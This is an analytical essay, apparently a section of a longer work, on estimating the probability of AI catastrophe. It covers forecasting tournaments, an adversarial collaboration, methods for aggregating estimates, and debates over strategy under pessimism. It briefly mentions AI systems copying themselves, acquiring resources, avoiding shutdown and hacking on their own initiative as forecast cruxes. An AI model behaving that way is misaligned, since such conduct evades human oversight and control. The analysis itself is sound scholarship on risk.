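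The choice of method changes whether pessimists or optimists have to defend a detailed story. Readers of Carlsmith's report can doubt each step towards catastrophe, while readers of *AI Survival Stories* have to explain how humanity survives. People tend to be sceptical of any specific story about the future, so the second method probably produces higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe from the same beliefs.

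Vredenburgh questions whether the four stories are separate barriers. AI of modest ability could spread through banks, armies and governments and gradually make them fragile, much as years of deregulation weakened banks before the financial crisis. A technical plateau might not prevent that. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI which caused extinction over hundreds of years would be too powerful to count as having plateaued. This keeps their definition consistent, but a plateau then requires AI to stop at a lower level, which makes it less likely.

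### When the stories fail together

The moderate optimist's 6% assumes that a story's chance is still 50% after the others have failed. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a hard world, where AI advances quickly and governments are careless, each story has an 80% chance of failing. In an easy world each has a 20% chance. Each story still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is:

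0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%

The risk that all four stories fail has more than tripled, from about 6% to about 20%, though each story considered alone still has a 50% chance of failing. If the four always succeeded or failed together, the risk would be 50%. Multiplying the chances still works if each one assumes that the earlier stories have failed. The first failure suggests that success is hard in general, so the chance of failure should rise from 50% to 68% for the second story, 76% for the third and 79% for the fourth. Using 50% for all four is the first of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes.

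One story's failure can also make another more likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. Had the safety system failed, the shock might have led to a ban. If such links are strong, the overall risk is lower than it would be if the stories were independent.

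### What the steps can and can't settle

The choice of steps can change the answer, and splitting the question doesn't tell anyone what probability to give each step. Suppose someone has no strong view about any of Carlsmith's six premises and gives each a 60% chance. The total is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Now combine the premises in pairs to make three: people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to, some of these systems do over $1 trillion of damage through misaligned power-seeking, and this grows into an existential catastrophe. If the same person gives each of these 60%, the total is 0.6³, or 21.6%, more than four times as high. To be consistent they would have to give each combined premise 36%, but few people would notice. Carlsmith did get about 5% from a three-premise version of his argument (65% × 35% × 20%), but he was trying to keep his numbers consistent, and he admitted that he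 was used to thinking in terms of the six.

The steps are much better at showing where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined chance of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but they gave the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The largest gap was over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, which they gave 5% and he gave 40%. They also gave a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while he gave 95%, a disagreement that is mostly about values. More evidence about the pace of AI progress would do little to settle either disagreement.

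Breaking the question into steps can also reveal disagreement between people who give the same overall estimate. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070 (10%) but serious failures very likely if the first three premises held (95%). The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two steps. If both became certain that people could build APS systems and kept their other estimates the same, Wallace's overall estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to 2.5%.

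## How reliable are the estimates, and why do they differ so much?

Splitting the question into steps doesn't show whose estimates to trust. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so researchers have instead tested how accurately people who give risk estimates predict events a few years away. They have also asked people who disagree about the risk to argue with each other, to see whether their views converge.

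### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade each other.

Forecasting tournaments usually pay for accuracy, but nobody would be left to collect for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also warn that nearer events that reliably indicate such distant outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore rewarded accurate short-range forecasts, persuasive arguments and correct guesses about what other participants would forecast. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, is based on the idea that the best way to predict what careful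 people will conclude is to think carefully yourself.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills over 10% of people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts (AI experts for the AI questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
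| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, with the experts putting the probability of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Survival to 2100 would be very weak evidence about which group's estimate was better. It is 99.6% likely on the superforecasters' estimate and 97% likely on the experts', so it would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

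Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

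Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane reasons. Discussion took place in slow comment threads, where one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, and many of the written explanations seemed hasty. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament. McCluskey also said many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely.

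Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' original figure.

How the organisers found participants probably matters too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a general belief about how fragile civilisation is could explain more easily than knowledge of AI.

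### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The scores are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so more badly. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
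|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad, gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who gave probabilities of 8% and 16%, did at least as well as the experts on this question.

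If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the real ratio is much smaller, and may be closer to the 3.7 to 1 from the Olympiad alone. The results are evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress, but the groups mainly disagreed about what powerful AI would do once it existed, which test scores don't directly measure.

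The forecasters were not too cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The record is therefore a poor guide to who would foresee a sudden break with the past, which is what the pessimists predict.

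Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions also had no significant correlation with their estimates of long-term risk up to 2100. This undercuts both the optimists' popular argument that the best forecasters aren't worried and the pessimists' that the people who saw AI coming are. It doesn't show that all the long-range estimates are equally good, because the overall accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about things like hydrogen prices, and a few dozen questions can't measure skill very precisely.

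The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Critics of the tournament said that participants had spread their attention too thinly and that some had barely heard the arguments about AI. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project that covered only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent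 31.

The estimates were of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than usual as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left people alive and prosperous did not count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

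Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4. Nobody in the concerned group, which was chosen for its worry about AI, ended above 55%, so none of them was close to Yudkowsky's view, at least on this narrow definition.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. The concerned group's list began with Soares's argument that survival needs many things to go right, but the sceptics' version of that list left it out.

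The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

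| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave such a finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

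The best question Rosenberg and colleagues found should therefore narrow the gap by about one point out of 22.7. (They put it at 1.2 points, or 5%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.) The gap shrinks only if the evaluators don't find these abilities, because Yael would then worry less. If they do find them, Yael's estimate rises far more than Blake's and the gap widens.

The sceptics expected to move so little partly because of arithmetic. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. But specific events would also have changed their estimates little. One question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. The Hugging Face attack involved that kind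 of hacking, though not necessarily that response from the developer. The median sceptic gave the whole event, both the power-seeking and the response, a 5% chance by 2030, and would have raised the chance of catastrophe only to 0.2% if it happened.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group would have cut its median estimate from 25% to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, had halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their estimates.

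The groups disagreed about what some developments would mean, even when they agreed on which ones to watch. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by over 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming.

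### The next thousand years

The groups did agree that powerful AI was probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their estimates were also much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

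| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The rows are medians, so they don't have to add up.)

How much each change contributed depends on whether we measure the gap as a ratio or in percentage points. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. Counting the milder outcomes reduces that to about 5 times, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3 times. In percentage points, counting the milder outcomes increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it.

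The remaining disagreement is largely about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. If they are right, people will have centuries to learn how to control AI, and the objection that there is only one critical try is much weaker.

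This stems from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. Neither approach is obviously wrong. Long arguments about the future have a poor record, but waiting for a demonstration would fail if the first clear one were the catastrophe itself.

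### Percentages or one in a million

Some of the variation comes from the form of the question. As part of the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave their answer as "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing examples such as the lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

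The graduates probably didn't hold either view. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because those are the smallest numbers people normally use, which would push the first version's answers up. The second version's examples included several very rare events, which could have pulled answers down. Because the survey changed the format and the examples together, it can't show how much each one mattered.

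An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But even a far smaller effect could matter. If the change of format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. The effect probably matters much less for people who give 20% or 90%, because they aren't trying to express a tiny number.

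### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the fullest case that governments should ignore these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory, or a good forecasting record.

No past cases resemble extinction caused by AI, so its probability can't be estimated the way an insurer estimates a driver's risk, from the accidents of thousands of similar drivers. Extrapolating from the deaths that AI has caused so far doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this would probably give a tiny probability, but it would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

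Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable model exists for how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

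This result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Only one in a hundred of the imaginary events has a true probability below 1%, and even for those the second forecaster is never wrong by more than a percentage point. A test using only rare events would detect exaggeration much faster. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the 1% estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Such a test can therefore detect exaggeration of small risks, though someone who judges floods and plane crashes well may still judge superintelligence badly.

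Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and stating a high p(doom) can signal loyalty to the AI safety community. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low because they argue that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

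Governments that must use somebody's estimates have been advised to choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because past research found that experts in a subject forecast worse. The tournament's scores have since weakened the case for that advice, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts were more accurate on AI.

Their main objection is political. A government that bans something has to explain why to the people who lose by it, and citing a forecaster's 10% estimate doesn't do that. Officials also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, for example, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%.

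Hinton has called such figures gut feelings and told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford agrees, and adds that even an accurate number can miss what matters. He recalls a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would get it from the mainframes it sold or from laptops. Similarly, even an accurate p(doom) misses something important if it leaves out the cause.

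### Deciding without a number

The usual reply is that refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid relying on one. Suppose a $50 billion safety programme would cut the chance of an AI disaster by a tenth, and the disaster would kill all 300 million people in a country whose government values each life at $10 million. The programme pays for itself if:

0.1 × p × 300 million × $10 million > $50 billion

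which is true whenever p is above about 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. A government that turns it down is acting as if the risk is lower than that, unless it doubts that the programme would work. It may never state a number, but its critics can work one out, and even the superforecasters' figure for extinction is over 20 times as high.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and they reject restrictions on AI development, expecting these restrictions to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. A rule that tests policies only against a negligible risk will reject any policy that is worthwhile only when the risk is substantial.

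Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, defends probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* as a way of holding forecasters to account, since others can then track who has been right about AI progress. This is a good argument for estimates about the next few years. It is weaker for estimates about 2100, because we have learned so little from forecasters' short-range accuracy about whose long-range estimates to trust.

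A middle position is to start with the decision. A risk researcher who corresponded with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that p(doom) matters only for specific decisions, and suggests first working out the probability at which a particular choice would change. It may then be enough to know whether the risk is above or below that threshold. For the $50 billion programme the threshold is 0.017%, so any estimate between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% is above it and leads to the same choice. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned similarly, saying that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

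That is true of precautions that require little sacrifice, but not of those that require a lot. If a measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, then estimates of 1% and 25% lead to opposite choices. A range is a fair description of what we know, but if the threshold falls inside it, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each estimate.

### Three ways to combine estimates

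Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 95%. We could take the mean, the median, or the geometric mean of the odds. To get the last of these, we multiply the three odds together and take the cube root:

(1/999 × 1/19 × 19)^(1/3) ≈ 0.1, or odds of 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%

This is the same as averaging the log odds. The 5% and the 95% are equally far from even odds in opposite directions, so they cancel, and the 0.1% pulls the result down. The table shows how each rule responds if one of the three people changes their answer.

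| Rule | 0.1%, 5%, 95% | Lowest answer becomes 0.0000001% | Highest answer becomes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9% | 0.1% | 4% |

The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless or exaggerated. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, for example, had to correct a typing error. The median also has the best supporting evidence. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, although it didn't beat extending current trends. But the median may not reflect the views of a large minority. If 40% of a group say 90% and the rest say 1%, the median is 1%, however good the minority's reasons.

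The geometric mean of odds makes sense if people have thought hard about how extreme their answers should be. Another advantage is that if a finding doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too. *Dissolving AI Risk* treats it as the default for estimates of this kind, while accepting that there is a reasonable argument for the simple mean. But the geometric mean gives enormous influence to anyone who answers with a tiny number. The 0.0000001% in the table is a real estimate from a sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, and it cuts the combined figure from 9% to 0.1%. The survey of graduates suggests that few people can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-billion risk by reflection. A single answer of zero makes the result zero. Some superforecasters answered zero to the tournament's extinction questions, and the calculations in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*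 leave those answers out.

The mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the three people has the correct picture of AI but has no idea which. Each picture then has a one-in-three chance of being true, and the overall probability is the average. If the three don't seem equally credible, the answer is a weighted mean. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, from the lowest estimate to the highest, it is:

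0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 11%

The pessimist's estimate gets only a tenth of the weight but contributes 9.5 of the 11 percentage points. This rule suits the dispute about AI best because the two sides mostly disagree about which picture of the future is correct, and more careful estimates within each picture would not settle that. It also requires people to state how much they trust each side. Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% before reading the tournament's results and at 20–25% afterwards, which is roughly what he would get by giving the experts' 3% between a quarter and a half of the weight.

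Averaging the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right, makes it hard to dismiss the pessimists and also hard to agree with them completely. If an optimist puts the chance of a bad outcome at 5% and a pessimist puts it at 95%, someone who gives the pessimist a one-in-ten chance of being right arrives at 14%. To reach 90%, they would have to be about 94% sure that the pessimist is right.

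## If success is very unlikely, is it still worth working for?

Yudkowsky argued against giving up in an April 2022 essay, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, even though he thought success very unlikely. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that doubling its chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Because people find it hard to keep working towards a goal they don't expect to reach, he proposed that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance, for example from 0.1% to 0.2%, earns about one bit. By this standard, it is better if someone can give a company's managers a clear warning, even if they ignore it, than if nobody can.

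The essay appeared on April Fools' Day, and Yudkowsky playfully agreed at the end that it was a joke. But Ladish (2022) reports in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* hearing Yudkowsky say nearly all of it at other times.

Rounding a 0.1% chance of a good outcome down to 0% hides how much is still at stake. A project that gained one bit would double that chance to 0.2%. Gowers valued a gain of 0.1 percentage points at over eight million lives, not counting future generations, so such a project would be well worth doing. It is harder to say which projects a pessimist should choose.

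### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky pictures the chance of survival as a logistic curve, which is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. Christiano disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims but liked the use of log odds, and gave a reason to expect this curve. Suppose alignment succeeds only if research reaches some threshold of quality, t, and that better research raises the expected quality, q, though luck also matters. With a suitable choice of units, and if the luck follows a logistic distribution, the chance of success is:

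P = 1 / (1 + 2^(t − q))

The chance of success is about 0.1% if research quality is ten units short of the threshold and 50% if it is exactly at the threshold. In either case, each extra unit of quality adds one bit to the log odds, doubling the odds.

People who disagree about the threshold can therefore still agree about how much a project helps. Christiano imagined a research success that lowered his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Both would count it as about one bit. Another commenter compared the two sides to survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that the shore is to the west. They may disagree about whether they will reach it, but they can agree on how far they have swum.

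Bits are a poor guide to how much a project is worth, though. One bit raises a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2%, but it raises a 50% chance to 67%, which saves about 167 times as many lives in expectation. Yudkowsky's own effort seems to have followed probability. He says he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed to have about a 50% chance, and that he is now trying a little less hard.

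Maximising log odds also leads to strange choices under uncertainty. One commenter compared a sure 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to lead to a 0.1% chance or a 1% chance. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log odds are equivalent to a sure chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising log odds would turn it down. They would also avoid finding out which of the two chances they had, because learning the answer would lower their log odds by 0.8 bits on average.

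Yudkowsky replied that probability is the right goal in the long run, and that log odds are a short-term guide for people who expect more opportunities later. He compared this to a gambler who refuses a bet with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy, because a bankrupt gambler can't place any more bets. Similarly, ten projects that each add one bit would together raise a 0.1% chance of success to about 51%. The tenth project adds 17 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the first, but only because the other nine came before it.

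But as the commenter pointed out, someone who expected all ten projects to succeed should already put the chance of survival at about 51%. A pessimist can't count on the later bits, so the value of the first bit depends on how likely the others are.

### Desperate measures

Yudkowsky warns that pessimists who bet everything on a clever scheme, because they expect everyone to die otherwise, rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If they dismiss five independent pieces of bad news, each with a 20% chance of being false, there is only a 0.03% chance that all five are false (0.2⁵) and their plan fits the real world. He also thinks that plans in a field this new nearly always turn out harder than they look, so one that seems to have a 40% chance of working has almost none. Such schemes usually also do harm, because they take effort away from work that might have helped.

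He gives similar reasons against lying, for instance about how much hope there is, to keep people calm or raise money. If good people lie, others have no reason to believe them when a real opportunity appears and everyone has to act together. Suppose a lie raises a small chance of survival by a tenth if nobody finds out and halves it if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the lie multiplies the chance of survival by:

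0.7 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.92

The lie therefore does harm on average, however small the chance of survival was to begin with.

Yudkowsky's example of breaking ethical rules is robbing a bank to help the poor. People who think this would have good consequences have usually overlooked others, such as probably getting caught and damaging their cause. He adds that there is even less reason to abandon one's ethics if doing so won't save the world. That argument depends on his pessimism, so it doesn't apply to someone convinced that a crime would save everyone. The arguments about trust and overlooked consequences apply whatever the odds.

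### If the pessimist might be wrong

Another commenter objected that a pessimist should favour projects that would work if the pessimist's own model is mistaken. Suppose someone is 90% sure that they live in a hard world, where the chance of survival is 0.1%, and gives 10% to a hopeful world, where it is 50%. If a project adds one bit in either world, the expected gain in percentage points is:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 16.7 = 1.76

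About 95% of this gain comes from the hopeful world. Even if that world had only a 1% chance of being real, it would still account for more than 60% of the gain.

This can reverse the ranking of two projects:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the hard world | 2 bits | None |
| Effect in the hopeful world | None | Half a bit |
| Expected gain in log odds | 1.8 bits | 0.05 bits |
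| Expected gain in the chance of survival | 0.27 points | 0.86 points |

Project A is 36 times as good if we count bits. Project B saves about three times as many lives.

In his essay, Yudkowsky accepts that his model could be wrong in a way that makes survival easier, but he thinks surprises more often make things harder. When engineers misunderstand something fundamental about rockets, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected. He also thinks that some lucky surprise is much more likely than the particular one that somebody's scheme requires. He expects that in the worlds that survive, people kept facing the facts until an unexpected opportunity came, and were then able to take it.

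The calculation already accounts for part of this answer, because it gives the hopeful world only a 10% chance. But that 10% may be spread across 20 different worlds, each with a 0.5% chance and each hopeful for a different reason. If project B works in only one of them, it adds 0.04 points, about a sixth of what project A adds. If it would help in most of them, it keeps most of its advantage. So a pessimist has good reason to prepare for being wrong, but should choose work that is useful in many of the ways they could be wrong. Training researchers might qualify, but a scheme that works only if one particular theory of AI is true would not.

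### Playing to your outs

Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky about the strategy but found talk of dying with dignity depressing, since it usually refers to terminally ill patients who accept death. He took his alternative, "playing to your outs", from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far enough behind gains nothing by trying to lose more slowly, and should instead play so that drawing an out would win the game. This holds even if only two of the 40 cards left in the deck are outs, which gives a 5% chance of drawing one next turn.

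He doesn't mean people should pick an unlikely scheme and assume it will work. If they can't see any outs, they should look for some, such as new approaches to alignment, talented researchers or policies that buy time. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it's reasonable to work on one even if the others are unlikely. If survival needs three independent things that each have a 10% chance, the overall chance is 0.1%, and doubling any one of the three chances still doubles it.

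The main criticism in the discussion of Ladish's essay was that card players know what is in their deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs. Someone who thinks they have found the only one may take terrible risks for it and ruin outs they never noticed. People playing to different outs could also get in each other's way. Since it is much easier to do great damage than to solve alignment, a few reckless readers could do more harm than many sensible ones do good.

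Ladish accepted that this was a legitimate concern, though he thought people drawn to rash plans tended to carry them out badly. He was more worried about discouragement, and said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans had hurt their motivation. He was confident only that his own phrase worked better for people like him. That seems right, because Yudkowsky's slogan is meant to stop people deceiving themselves, while Ladish's is meant to stop them giving up.

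### Does greater danger make safety work more valuable?

Many people who work on existential risk care about future generations as well as people alive today. They often assume that the greater the danger, the more it is worth spending to reduce it. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, showed that this assumption can be false.

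His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. And we can change the risk only in our own century. Suppose we cut that risk by a fraction f, so that it falls from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving this century then rises by:

r − (1 − f)r = f × r

If we do survive, we get this century and perhaps some later ones. We reach the end of the next century with probability 1 − r, the end of the one after that with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The value of surviving is therefore:

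v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r

Multiplying the two gives the value of the cut:

f × r × v / r = f × v

The risk has cancelled out. If r is 20%, halving it adds 10 percentage points to our chance of survival, and surviving is worth five centuries, so the cut is worth half a century. If r is 2%, halving it adds only one point, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the cut is again worth half a century. When the danger is greater both now and later, reducing it now is more likely to save us, but the future we can expect afterwards is shorter.

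Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less to a pessimist than to an optimist, at 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 2%. The result is also fairly robust. If we could cut the risk by 10% in every century, not just our own, a pessimist who puts it at 20% should value this at only five-ninths of a century. If each century is more valuable than the last, the cut is worth more to everyone, but its value rises faster for an optimist than for a pessimist.

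Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) presents this as an argument for optimism. But the model's result depends on how high the risk really is, especially in later centuries, and believing that the risk is low doesn't make the future any longer.

### The time of perils

Thorstad's result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger never ends. Some pessimists believe instead in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Thorstad illustrates the difference with someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If this lasts only a weekend, they should spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to enjoy the time they have.

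He calculated the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century until the danger passes:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts for only one century, and the risk in each later century is s, the value of the cut becomes f × r × v / s. The present risk no longer cancels out, so a given fractional cut is worth more when this century's risk is higher. If a second century is equally dangerous, humanity has to survive that one too, which multiplies most of the value by 1 − r. This makes little difference if the risk is 20%, but at 99.9% it makes the cut about a thousand times less valuable. People who put the odds of a good outcome near zero can therefore appeal to a long future only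 if the danger is confined to one century.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Pessimists blame new technology for today's danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Ord and others hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would cut the risk a thousandfold. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks in the next century at only 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. Growing wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety, but safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

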